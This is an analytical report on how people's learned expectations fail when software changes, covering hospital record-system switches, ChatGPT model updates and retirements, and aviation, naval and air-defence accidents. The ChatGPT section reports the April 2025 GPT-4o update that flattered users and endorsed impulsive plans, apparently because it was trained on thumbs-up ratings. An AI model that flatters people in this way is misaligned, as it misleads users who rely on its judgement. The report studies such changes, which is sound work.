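The Seattle hospital used the same software but could learn from Pittsburgh's experience. Del Beccaro and colleagues report that leaders of the two hospitals worked together before Seattle's launch. Seattle's staff prepared standard sets of orders to save time, kept a way to get emergency drugs without the computer, and encouraged doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. The Pittsburgh hospital later reversed the rise in deaths, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety*.

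Old habits are a poor explanation for the Pittsburgh deaths. Slips are more likely under time pressure, so some may have occurred, but having to wait for a child to be registered is not an error of habit. The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006) cites another study at the same hospital that found less harm from drugs after order entry was introduced. If prescribing mistakes had caused the extra deaths, harm from drugs should have increased. The dispute also concerns the introduction of order entry, not a move from one order-entry program to another, so it is weak evidence about the effects of updates.

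### Comparisons with hospitals that did not switch

In a before-and-after study at one hospital, researchers can mistake any other change for an effect of the software. Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016), in *Adverse inpatient outcomes during the transition to a new electronic health record system*, reduced this problem by comparing 17 US hospitals that switched with 399 control hospitals in the same regions. Miake-Lye and colleagues classify it as a study of moves between software systems. The patients were on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the researchers included only hospitals that switched in a single day, and examined the 90 days before and after the switch.

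At the hospitals that switched systems, the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 6.74% to 7.15%, according to Healthcare Dive. Barnett and colleagues compared this change with the change at control hospitals, so that anything affecting the whole region, such as a bad flu season, would largely cancel out. They found no statistically significant effect on deaths, readmissions or adverse safety events.

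This makes a large rise in deaths after a typical switch unlikely, at least among older patients. It is consistent with the doubling of some errors at the New York clinic, because most prescribing errors don't kill anyone and many never reach the patient. A wrong dose that a pharmacist catches would count in Abramson's study but not in Barnett's.

*Looking Behind the Curtain* describes how Intermountain Healthcare, a hospital group in Utah and Idaho, replaced its own clinical software with a commercial system one region at a time. This let researchers follow 41 monthly measures and use regions still on the old software as controls. According to the results summarised by Miake-Lye and colleagues, emergency department waiting times rose at once and recovered within a year. Blood pressure control in people with diabetes worsened in all four regions with data, and returned to its earlier level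 in two of them within 7 to 16 months. The ten patient safety measures showed no consistent pattern.

A temporary decline followed by recovery is consistent with staff replacing old habits, but also with staff learning a new program from scratch while its developers fixed it.

### The Veterans Affairs record system

The software itself can cause a lot of trouble, as it did at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). In 2018 the department hired Cerner, now part of Oracle, to replace its hospitals' record system, which the VA had built itself. *Like One Long Battle* describes how the first hospital switched systems on 24 October 2020, just as local COVID-19 cases began to surge. Staff had to learn the new system during an emergency that would have disrupted their work anyway.

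An audit by the department's inspector general, VA OIG, found that hundreds of major performance incidents had affected the first five hospitals. BTW Media gives the audit's count as 826 between October 2020 and March 2024, lasting about 1,909 hours in total. If none of them overlapped, a major incident was under way for about one hour in every 16. The inspector general's January 2026 report, as quoted by MeriTalk, mentions 360 incidents that contributed to the decision to halt the programme in April 2023, so the lower figure may cover only the period before the halt.

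BTW Media also reports that the software sent thousands of doctors' orders to an unknown queue. The software was at fault, but doctors' experience with older systems could have made the fault more dangerous. A doctor who had worked for years with a program that delivered every order would have had little reason to check that the new program did the same.

Legis1 reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog agency, interviewed 71 users in 2023 and 2024, and 58 of them said the new system had increased risks to patients. These are the opinions of selected users, so they don't show how many patients were harmed.

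Later updates also caused trouble. The Spokesman-Review describes an emergency patch after which technical support warned users of "massive degradation issues, freezing issues and delays in reconnecting". An error a nurse made that day might have come from following an old routine or from a frozen screen.

The department planned to bring the system to 13 more sites in 2026, beginning with four in Michigan in April, according to Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026). Telecare Aware's *VA's EHR goes live with four more centers* reports that another group, including the hospital in Dayton, Ohio, has also started to use it. FedScoop reports that some of the inspector general's recommendations were still open when a member of Congress asked why the department was pressing ahead. If the software has become more stable, fewer of the errors at the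 new sites would come from software faults, so these sites could provide better evidence than the first ones.

### How much of the harm comes from old habits

None of these studies measured how much old habits contributed to errors, and it can't be worked out from their figures. Other errors at the New York clinic rose by about 9 per 100 prescriptions in the first twelve weeks. Habits might account for none of that rise or most of it. They could even have caused more errors than the rise shows, because the new program's checks may have prevented others at the same time.

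Moves from paper to software provide a rough comparison, since the doctors involved have no habits from an earlier program. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* describes a randomised trial in which potentially harmful errors in children's prescriptions rose by 62% during the first 70 days after a switch from paper to software. The overall rate of clinical prescribing errors hardly changed. Potentially harmful errors can therefore rise early on without interference from an older program, though the doctors still had habits from working on paper.

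Westbrook, Baysari and colleagues (2013), in *The safety of electronic prescribing*, audited 629 admissions to two Sydney hospitals and attributed 42.4% of prescribing errors to the electronic systems. They sorted the errors by mechanism, such as choosing the wrong item from a menu. A doctor who has used another program may make that error because the right item was in that position in the old menu, but a newcomer can also make it by accidentally clicking on the line above the one she wants.

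According to *EHRs threaten patient safety long after startup*, three-quarters of one set of safety investigations into record systems involved unsafe technology, and the rest involved unsafe use of it. Software upgrades and modifications were among the most common sources of concern, even many years after a system was introduced. Errors from old habits would mostly count as unsafe use, but that quarter of cases may understate how often they occur, because most of the investigations found more than one cause and staff may not report slips they corrected or never noticed.

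Slower work and temporary staffing can also make errors rise or fall, even if nobody's habits have changed. A doctor who needs twice as long to write a prescription has less time to check it, and a hospital may bring in extra staff for only the first few weeks after the launch.

Researchers could isolate the effect of habit by counting errors that would have been the correct action in the old program, as Besnard and Cacitti did with their students' key presses. Abramson's team sorted errors by what was wrong with the prescription, which doesn't show why doctors made them. *Medication Safety Amid Technological Change* (Reale, Ariosto and colleagues, 2023) describes usability tests that one hospital's nurses took part in before the hospital changed its system for scanning drugs at the bedside. The tests covered common and problem-prone tasks. Watching nurses in tests like these could help researchers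 spot errors of habit, such as reaching for a button where it used to be.

Old habits probably caused some of the temporary rise in errors, but less than faults, delays and unfamiliarity with the new system combined. The experiment with nursing students and two versions of a record system supports this estimate, though old habits might affect experienced doctors more than students.

### Alerts and updated diagnostic models

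None of these hospital studies followed clinicians who had learned one version of a diagnostic model and then received a retrained one, so they include no real case like that of the hypothetical doctor whose updated model errs on elderly patients.

Of the changes in these studies, changes to drug warnings come closest to an automated system changing its behaviour, because they alter what a doctor can expect from an alert. Miake-Lye and colleagues describe a hospital system where drug interaction warnings rose sixfold after a move to new software. Adjustments then cut the number by 51%, which would still leave about three times as many as before the move. In that study and another, doctors accepted only 7.5% to 13% of alerts after the switch.

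Doctors who dismiss most alerts may be right to do so, since many warn of interactions that don't matter for the patient. This becomes dangerous if developers later remove the useless warnings and doctors keep dismissing the rest at the same rate. Neither figure shows whether that happened. To find out, researchers would have to check whether doctors accepted a larger share of alerts after the useless ones were removed, and how many important alerts they dismissed before they adjusted.

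## What users of language models did when versions changed

Hospital staff usually know the day their software will change. But people who use a language model, a program that writes answers to typed requests, may open the same page as yesterday and get answers from a different model. The best-documented case is OpenAI's ChatGPT. It had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

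### Changes behind the same screen

When OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 in June 2026, existing conversations continued on GPT-5.5, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), a log of changes to apps. A user could therefore return to a half-finished conversation and get the next answer from a different model.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 24 April and scheduled its retirement for 14 October, less than six months later (凤凰网, *OpenAI GPT-5.5模型10月14日下线*, 2026). In October, the company began bringing GPT-6 to all tiers of ChatGPT (Moon, *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, 2026). In November, it announced that GPT-5.6 would retire on 23 December and that GPT-6.2 Sol would become the default (Qué!, *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto*, 2026).

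A model can also change while keeping its name. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) describes an update that made answers easier to read, with fewer long lists.

New versions are often better on average. In August 2026 OpenAI moved free users from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Luna. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that answers with a factual error were about 62% less common with the new model in OpenAI's own test on financial, medical and legal questions. But that figure does not show whether the remaining errors were where users had learned to look for them.

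### The same questions in March and June 2023

The best-known measurements of such changes come from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. On a task of judging whether numbers were prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 50% to 76%.

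Critics objected that some of the decline was a change in behaviour or format, not a loss of ability, and the study's data support them. The June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite (not prime), and because half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, always giving that answer would score 50%. It had also stopped writing out its working, although the question asked for it. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, 70% of its answers passed.

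A change in a model's behaviour can still matter to someone who has learned to use it. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the prime-number questions by 24 percentage points in March and by almost nothing in June. For GPT-3.5, the same request made little difference in March but added 16 points in June. A user who had learned in March which model benefited from this technique would have been wrong about both models by June.

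Average accuracy also hid changes in individual answers. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical licensing exam fell by about 4 points, but 12% of its answers changed. The June version must therefore have made new errors on between 4% and 8% of the questions. Some answers would have changed even without an update, because these models' answers vary from one run to the next. When Chen and colleagues ran a single version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey, 3% to 7% of its answers changed, compared with 27% between the March and June versions.

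The study had no human participants, so it shows what users would have had to relearn but not whether they did.

### Prompts that fail on a new version

A prompt is the text that a user or program gives a model. People refine prompts by trial and error, so a saved prompt reflects what its writer learned about one version of the model and can become outdated, just as a person's knowledge can.

*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how changing language models affected Tursio, a company whose software lets employees search business data. Its prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The company could find these failures because it had a large set of tests, which someone who types requests into ChatGPT lacks.

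More detailed prompts may work less reliably after a model update. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested successive versions of six model families on judging how well documents matched a search. For nearly all of them, updates caused more new errors with a prompt based on a detailed rubric than with a simpler one. Returning to the old version did not always solve the problem, because when the new version was better, going back could lose more correct answers than the upgrade had. The comparison covers only two prompts and one kind of task, but it suggests that users who have adapted most closely to a version may have the most to redo.

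*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) used six benchmarks to look for a signal, such as the model's confidence, that shows which answers became worse after an update. The new model's confidence was the best signal for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but comparing the two versions worked better for harder mathematics and code. Most users can't make that comparison because they no longer have the old version.

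### The overly agreeable update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about a day.

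OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured excessive agreement, and the company released the update. It later concluded that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the excessive agreement, since such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The user trial had a similar weakness, because people may prefer a version that flatters them.

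An update like this misleads users who trust the model as they did before, even if they understand every word of its answers. Suppose the old version praised 80% of good business plans and 30% of bad ones. If a plan had an even chance of being good, praise would raise that chance to 73%. If the new version praises 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones, praise raises it only to 51%. A user who still assumes 73% will be much too confident.

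OpenAI did not report how many people acted on such answers. Its account shows that users can expose a conspicuous, unannounced change within days. A version that praised 40% of bad plans, up from 30%, would have been much harder to notice.

### The replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, long enough for many users to get used to it. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

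In September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had selected, including the restored GPT-4o. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas, and preferred its style and warmth.

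*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first days of the protest. Users described learning GPT-4o's quirks, working out how to phrase requests and building their work around the kind of answer it gave. Users found GPT-5 less creative, less reliable for complex work and less pleasant. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) reports that people on Reddit also complained that their writing and coding routines had broken.

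These people knew that the model had changed. Their complaints show that relearning took effort, but the complaints are poor evidence of negative transfer because there were no newcomers for comparison.

### Expectations, attachment, price and defects

Lai found signs of dependence on GPT-4o for work in about 13% of the posts and of emotional attachment in about 27%, with some posts showing both. Wu studied a larger set of 61,846 posts, of which 22,879 gave a reason for keeping the model. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 31% mentioned the model's style or answer quality. Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a shared history of working together, the reason closest to what the user had learned through practice. *Fortune* reported that some users were building their own versions of GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users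 are building DIY versions*), which also suggests attachment more than outdated expectations.

Comparing established users with newcomers would help separate outdated expectations from real defects, as it would with crashes after car updates. People attached to the old model may object even when the new one does the same work better. Users can also complain about price when the answers have not changed. Posts about prices and usage limits rose after Anthropic released Claude 4, although it had the most favourable reception of any release Rahimzadeh and colleagues studied.

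A comparison of Reddit posts before and after each release found that the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points after GPT-5, the largest rise for any OpenAI release. It rose by 16 points after the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mainly because a rush of new users kept encountering errors and failed access. Users can therefore react badly to a release even when they don't have outdated expectations.

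Complaints about GPT-5 eased after OpenAI released GPT-5.1. The posts can't show whether users adapted, the new model was better, or people got tired of protesting.

Users can also misidentify what has changed. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems several times on each of three models and scored the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini averaged almost the same for empathy (8.7 and 8.8). GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.2 compared with 8.4), but its advice was less safe (9.3 compared with 9.7).

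The test doesn't prove the users wrong, because Keeman and Keeman used a small GPT-5 model outside ChatGPT, and their own automated scoring tool may have missed the warmth that people valued. But users would have trouble noticing either safety change, since few people have enough conversations about a crisis to compare two versions.

### What complaints leave out

People who post under #keep4o want to keep GPT-4o, so the hashtag leaves out nearly everyone who preferred GPT-5 or didn't care. A few active people can also account for many posts. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each.

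OpenAI justified the final retirement of GPT-4o by pointing out that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Only paying subscribers could choose it, so the share among those who had the choice was probably higher. Even 0.1% of 100 million daily users would be 100,000 people.

The more serious problem for research on outdated knowledge is that people don't complain about changes they haven't noticed. Suppose an update changes a model's writing style for a million users and worsens its answers to one kind of tax question for 50,000 of them. If 1% of the million complain about the style, that makes 10,000 complaints. If 1% of the 50,000 discover the tax errors and 1% of those complain, that makes five, even though the tax errors could do far more harm.

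Some complaints may also be about changes that never happened. In the experiment with Civil War portraits, people were no better than chance at telling when a model had been switched.

### Fixed versions and retirement notices

OpenAI now usually gives notice before it retires a model from ChatGPT. The Decoder reports notice periods of 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3.

| Model | Notice | Retirement date |
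|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 weeks | 13 February 2026 |
| GPT-4.5 | 30 days | 27 June 2026 |
| o3 | 90 days | 26 August 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 weeks | 14 October 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 | About 4 weeks | 23 December 2026 |

OpenAI moves organisations to its newest models automatically, but they can turn on some older models for a limited period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. After the April 2025 rollback, the company also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

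Software developers can often keep a model longer than ChatGPT users can, because OpenAI lets developers' programs use some models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, after retiring them from ChatGPT (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Developers can also choose a dated version, which is meant to stay the same, instead of a general name that OpenAI can point at a newer model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and others tested one such general name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

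A dated version may not be the one that people knew. As Wu points out, the latest dated GPT-4o is from November 2024, although OpenAI kept updating the model in ChatGPT after that. Dated versions also may not always stay fixed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave opposite results in May and June 2026, and infers that OpenAI had silently updated it. This is a single case with eight runs each month. All eight runs in June gave exactly zero, which might also point to a fault in the test.

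*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using fixed versions where possible and repeating tests after every update. Tursio's experience shows that such tests can find failures, but none of these studies compared the mistakes of users who had a fixed version or a notice with those of users who had neither.

Users have protested even when OpenAI gave notice that it would retire a model. Wu found more posts around the final retirement of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had announced two weeks ahead, than around its sudden removal in August 2025. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users also objected to that planned retirement, with some calling GPT-6.2 inferior. But people can be angry about losing a model and still use its replacement well, so protest is a poor measure of whether notice works. In the experiment with coloured rings, even a vague warning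 made people's estimates more accurate.

Staying on a fixed version only delays relearning, and someone who waits until that version is retired may have to adjust to several versions' worth of changes at once. The delay is most useful to people who try their usual tasks on both the old and new versions while both are available.

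## Accident investigations in aviation, shipping and air defence

Recorders can show accident investigators what an operator did, to the second, but the investigators usually have to infer what the operator believed. Researchers who read people's posts about a changed chatbot can see how those people feel about it but have to guess what they did.

Four well-known cases involve people whose training or experience did not fit the automation they were using. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents are the only ones in which a familiar machine had clearly changed. At Nagoya in 1994 and on the USS John S. McCain in 2017, people had moved from one machine to another. In the Patriot shootings of 2003, there is no sign that the system had changed.

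### A new function on the Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines bought the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft their pilots already flew. Boeing had added a function called MCAS. When a sensor indicates that the aircraft is close to a stall, MCAS pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The two crashes killed 346 people.

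Pilots who came from earlier 737s had learned a response that no longer worked. On those aircraft, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser from driving the nose further down. Boeing disabled this cut-off for MCAS because a pilot would often be pulling back when MCAS was supposed to act. Pilots could still stop MCAS with two switches between the seats, but first they had to work out what was wrong.

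The Lion Air pilots had no description of MCAS, whereas the steelworker who died at ASCOMETAL knew that his control was reversed. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, told the victims' families that the missing guidance in manuals and training had made it harder for crews to respond.

According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing's safety assessment also followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), which the article quotes, concluded that the assumptions about pilots' responses were wrong and did not fit Boeing's rating of the hazard as "major", well below the most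 severe category.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined these assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but Aerospace America reports that the tests left out alerts such as the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Unlike the accident crews, the test pilots therefore did not have to find the fault among several warnings.

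Missing guidance did not make a crash inevitable. AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience* notes that another crew had similar trouble in the same Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight. That crew landed safely after using the standard procedures, which the pilots of flight 610 did not use.

These accidents are the clearest case of a familiar system that changed without its operators' knowledge, and KNKT treated the missing guidance as a contributing factor. But nobody has shown that a pilot pulled back on the column because that had worked on an older 737. Any pilot would pull back if the aircraft's nose were dropping. Experience with older versions may have made the pilots slower to see why pulling back wasn't enough, but that would be a false expectation rather than a capture slip. The NTSB's report doesn't help settle this because, as the NTSB stated,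 it did not analyse the pilots' actions.

### Training for the differences between aircraft

Aviation's standard answer to this problem is differences training, which teaches pilots who move between variants of the same aircraft only what has changed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, grades this training in five levels according to how much the differences affect the pilot's work.

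| Level | How the pilot learns the differences |
|---|---|
| A | Reading, such as a bulletin or revised manual pages |
| B | Taught material, such as slides, videos or a computer course |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces the systems concerned |
| D | Practice of whole manoeuvres on a more complete training device |
| E | Practice in a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself |

In level A or B training, a pilot can learn that a control now works differently. From level C upwards, she also practises using it. The experiments with Phoenician letters suggest that she should practise under time pressure.

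The FAA accepted level B training for pilots moving from the previous 737 to the MAX, so they could qualify with a computer course and no simulator session. Boeing had a reason to prefer this, because simulator time would have cost its customers money. Boeing had also extended MCAS from rare high-speed manoeuvres to ordinary low-speed flight without telling the FAA staff who decided on the training. Those staff agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the course did not cover it either.

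Evaluators can grade only the differences they know about, and they depend on the manufacturer to list them, so the grading failed before anyone had to choose between slides and a simulator. Even a higher training level might not have saved the Lion Air crew, because a simulator session teaches little about a function the instructor has never heard of.

The Ethiopian crash shows the limits of a written notice. After the first accident, Boeing and the FAA sent out instructions for dealing with a false MCAS activation, which amounts to level A training. The Ethiopian pilots switched the system off, as instructed, but the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand, so they switched the system back on. They can't have been relying on outdated knowledge of MCAS when they turned it off, but they lacked practice with the next step, moving the stabiliser by hand.

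Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA required simulator training that covered MCAS. Boeing also changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly.

### The autopilot at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan. Only seven people survived. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs the last 100 seconds from the aircraft's recorders.

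The first officer, who was flying, accidentally triggered the lever for a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs. The captain noticed within about five seconds. One of them then switched on the autopilots, probably to return to the normal descent path. But the go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots commanded a climb.

The captain told the first officer to push the control wheel forward. This moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser, to bring the nose down. It did not disconnect the autopilots, which tilted the stabiliser to raise the nose. The stabiliser has much more effect than the elevators, and within about 20 seconds it had reached its limit. The first officer then switched the autopilots off, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. When an automatic stall-protection function increased the engines' thrust, the nose rose further.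 The captain took over and pushed the wheel fully forward, asking what was the matter, but the nose kept rising until the aircraft stalled.

Before he moved to the A300, the captain had been a first officer on two versions of the Boeing 747. The commission considered three explanations for his orders to keep pushing. He may not have realised that the autopilots were on, he may have thought that the first officer had cancelled the go-around mode, or he may have believed, from flying the 747, that he could override the autopilots by hand. The commission did not choose among these explanations, and only the last involves negative transfer.

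His experience on the 747 is also missing from the 12 causal factors that the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed. One factor is that neither pilot sufficiently understood the mode change or the override function, which the commission blamed partly on Airbus's unclear manual. However, the commission proposed that Japan study how autopilots differ between manufacturers, because these differences matter for training pilots who change aircraft.

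There are good reasons to doubt that experience on the 747 was to blame. The captain had commanded the A300 for nearly 17 months. The first officer had flown no other type for the airline, yet he kept pushing too, although on the captain's orders. He also seems to have pressed the stabiliser trim switch three times, though it has no effect while an autopilot is on. Crews on three earlier flights, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, had struggled similarly with an Airbus autopilot.

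Pilots could have learned the wrong lesson from the A300 alone. While the autopilot is lining up with the descent path, a pilot may assist it by pushing on the control wheel, and the commission thought the crew may have assumed that this worked throughout the approach. In most other modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms disconnected the autopilot, but in go-around mode the autopilot stayed engaged and moved the stabiliser to oppose the push. This is therefore mainly a case of misunderstood behaviour, in which a familiar action has a different effect in a rarely used mode.

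The crew's Airbus manual cautioned against overriding the autopilot in go-around mode, but it also described the override as a protection against a faulty autopilot and gave no criterion for telling the two situations apart. The captain had trained on a simulator in Thailand that reportedly did not reproduce the override in this mode. Airbus had added a training exercise on the danger after the 1991 incident, but the captain's training checklist did not include it.

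An update would probably have prevented the accident. In June 1993 Airbus offered a modification that made a strong push disconnect the autopilots in go-around mode as well, at heights above 400 feet. Because Airbus called it "recommended" and not "mandatory", China Airlines decided to install it whenever a flight computer needed repair, and none did in the ten months before the crash. Updates therefore don't always cause the mismatch, since this one would have made the aircraft behave as its pilots seem to have expected. But installing it one aircraft at a time would have meant that the same push had different effects on different aircraft.

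### Touch-screen steering on the USS John S. McCain

Ten sailors died on 21 August 2017 when the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore after turning across its path. According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the turn began about five minutes before the collision. The helmsman was having trouble steering while also adjusting the speed, so the captain ordered a second sailor, in the next seat, to take over the throttles. While transferring the throttles on the ship's control console, the crew accidentally transferred the steering as well.

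The helmsman reported that he had lost steering, although control had only moved to the next seat. The transfer also returned the rudder to the centre, so the ship began to turn left. The second sailor then slowed one of the two propeller shafts without realising that the throttles were not linked, and the other shaft kept turning the ship for another 68 seconds. The crew regained control too late, from a station in the stern about three minutes after the helmsman's report.

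Several of the sailors controlling the steering that morning were on loan from the USS Antietam. The Navy found that the two ships' steering systems differed significantly and that the sailors' training had not made up for the differences. For these sailors, the system had changed, even though nobody had altered either ship.

Besnard and Cacitti matched their students' wrong key presses to correct ones on the earlier system, but the Navy did not match any of the wrong actions on the McCain to a correct action on the Antietam. Old habits may have played a part, but the evidence for ignorance is much stronger, and a sailor who had never seen the Antietam could have made the same mistakes. In a separate summary, the US Navy says that nobody on the bridge team, including the captain and his second-in-command, had proper training in using the console when steering fails. The senior officer responsible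 for training standards did not understand how to transfer steering between stations.

About 40 minutes before the confusion began, the captain had ordered the console switched to a backup manual mode. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* concludes that this removed a safeguard against transferring steering by accident. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. In findings reprinted by PassageMaker, it also said that the design of the touch-screen controls made the crew's errors more likely.

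*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, quotes a Navy review that criticised designers for adding automation without considering operators who are skilled with older equipment. The Navy evidently saw this as a general problem. The criticism doesn't establish what any sailor on the McCain misunderstood, and the mismatch between the automation and operators' skills was one of many findings in that case.

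### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot, a highly automated US air defence system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that three aircrew died. A third Patriot unit mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which responded by bombing a radar. Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles in the same campaign, so two of the 11 targets they hit were friendly.

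The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Such an alert means that the Patriot crew may be under attack, so they have little time to question it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the American finding that the Patriot crew believed they were defending themselves and followed existing procedures. It attributes the misidentification to a failure of the Tornado's transponder, which should have identified the aircraft as friendly. FlightGlobal (2004) adds that the transponder had seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally.

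The British inquiry blamed a wider range of factors. In a statement to Parliament, the defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) listed the transponder, the Patriot's wide criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, and rules of engagement that did not protect friendly aircraft well enough. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* also lists crew training and the fact that the battery was operating on its own.

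Wide criteria, like a low threshold in a spam filter, catch more real threats but also produce more false alarms. Suppose the criteria fit every real anti-radiation missile but also one friendly flight in 1,000. If 10,000 friendly flights pass a battery for every such missile, 10 of its 11 alerts will be false. A crew that had trained mainly against simulated missile attacks would have learned to expect most alerts to be real.

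The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, similarly found that crews had learned in training to trust the Patriot's software, and that the system operated largely automatically. This arrangement was suited to heavy missile attacks. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. The board also criticised poor identification of aircraft and the failure to combine data from the Patriot's radar and other sensors.

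John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army had automated the work without preparing people well enough to supervise it, and that crews trusted the system uncritically. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published his account, describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. Hawley knew the system and its crews well, but his account is an expert's judgement and doesn't measure how much anyone trusted the Patriot before the shootings.

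None of these investigations attributes the shootings to a software update that made the crews' knowledge outdated. The crews' trust was misplaced, but the system's weakness was not new. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board's remark that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that the board was puzzled why nobody had fixed it. If anything had changed, it was the number of friendly aircraft, which was far higher than a crew would meet in a drill against missiles.

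### Hindsight and the changes that went well

The two inquiries into the Tornado differed in emphasis. The American summary emphasised the aircraft's transponder, while the British one gave more attention to the Patriot. Both could be correct about the facts, since investigators can choose which failure to emphasise when several had to occur together. None of these choices shows what percentage of the accident was due to outdated expectations.

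The Nagoya crash had 12 causal factors, and correcting any one of several could have prevented it. The commission had a cockpit recording but could not determine which pilot had switched on the autopilots. When the captain said "disengage it", he might have meant the automatic throttle or the go-around mode. It is even harder to determine which aircraft a pilot was thinking of.

A reader who knows the outcome can also see a mismatch more easily than the people involved could. A steering console with an unfamiliar menu looks like an obvious hazard after a collision, but beforehand it was one of many differences between two ships, most of which caused no harm.

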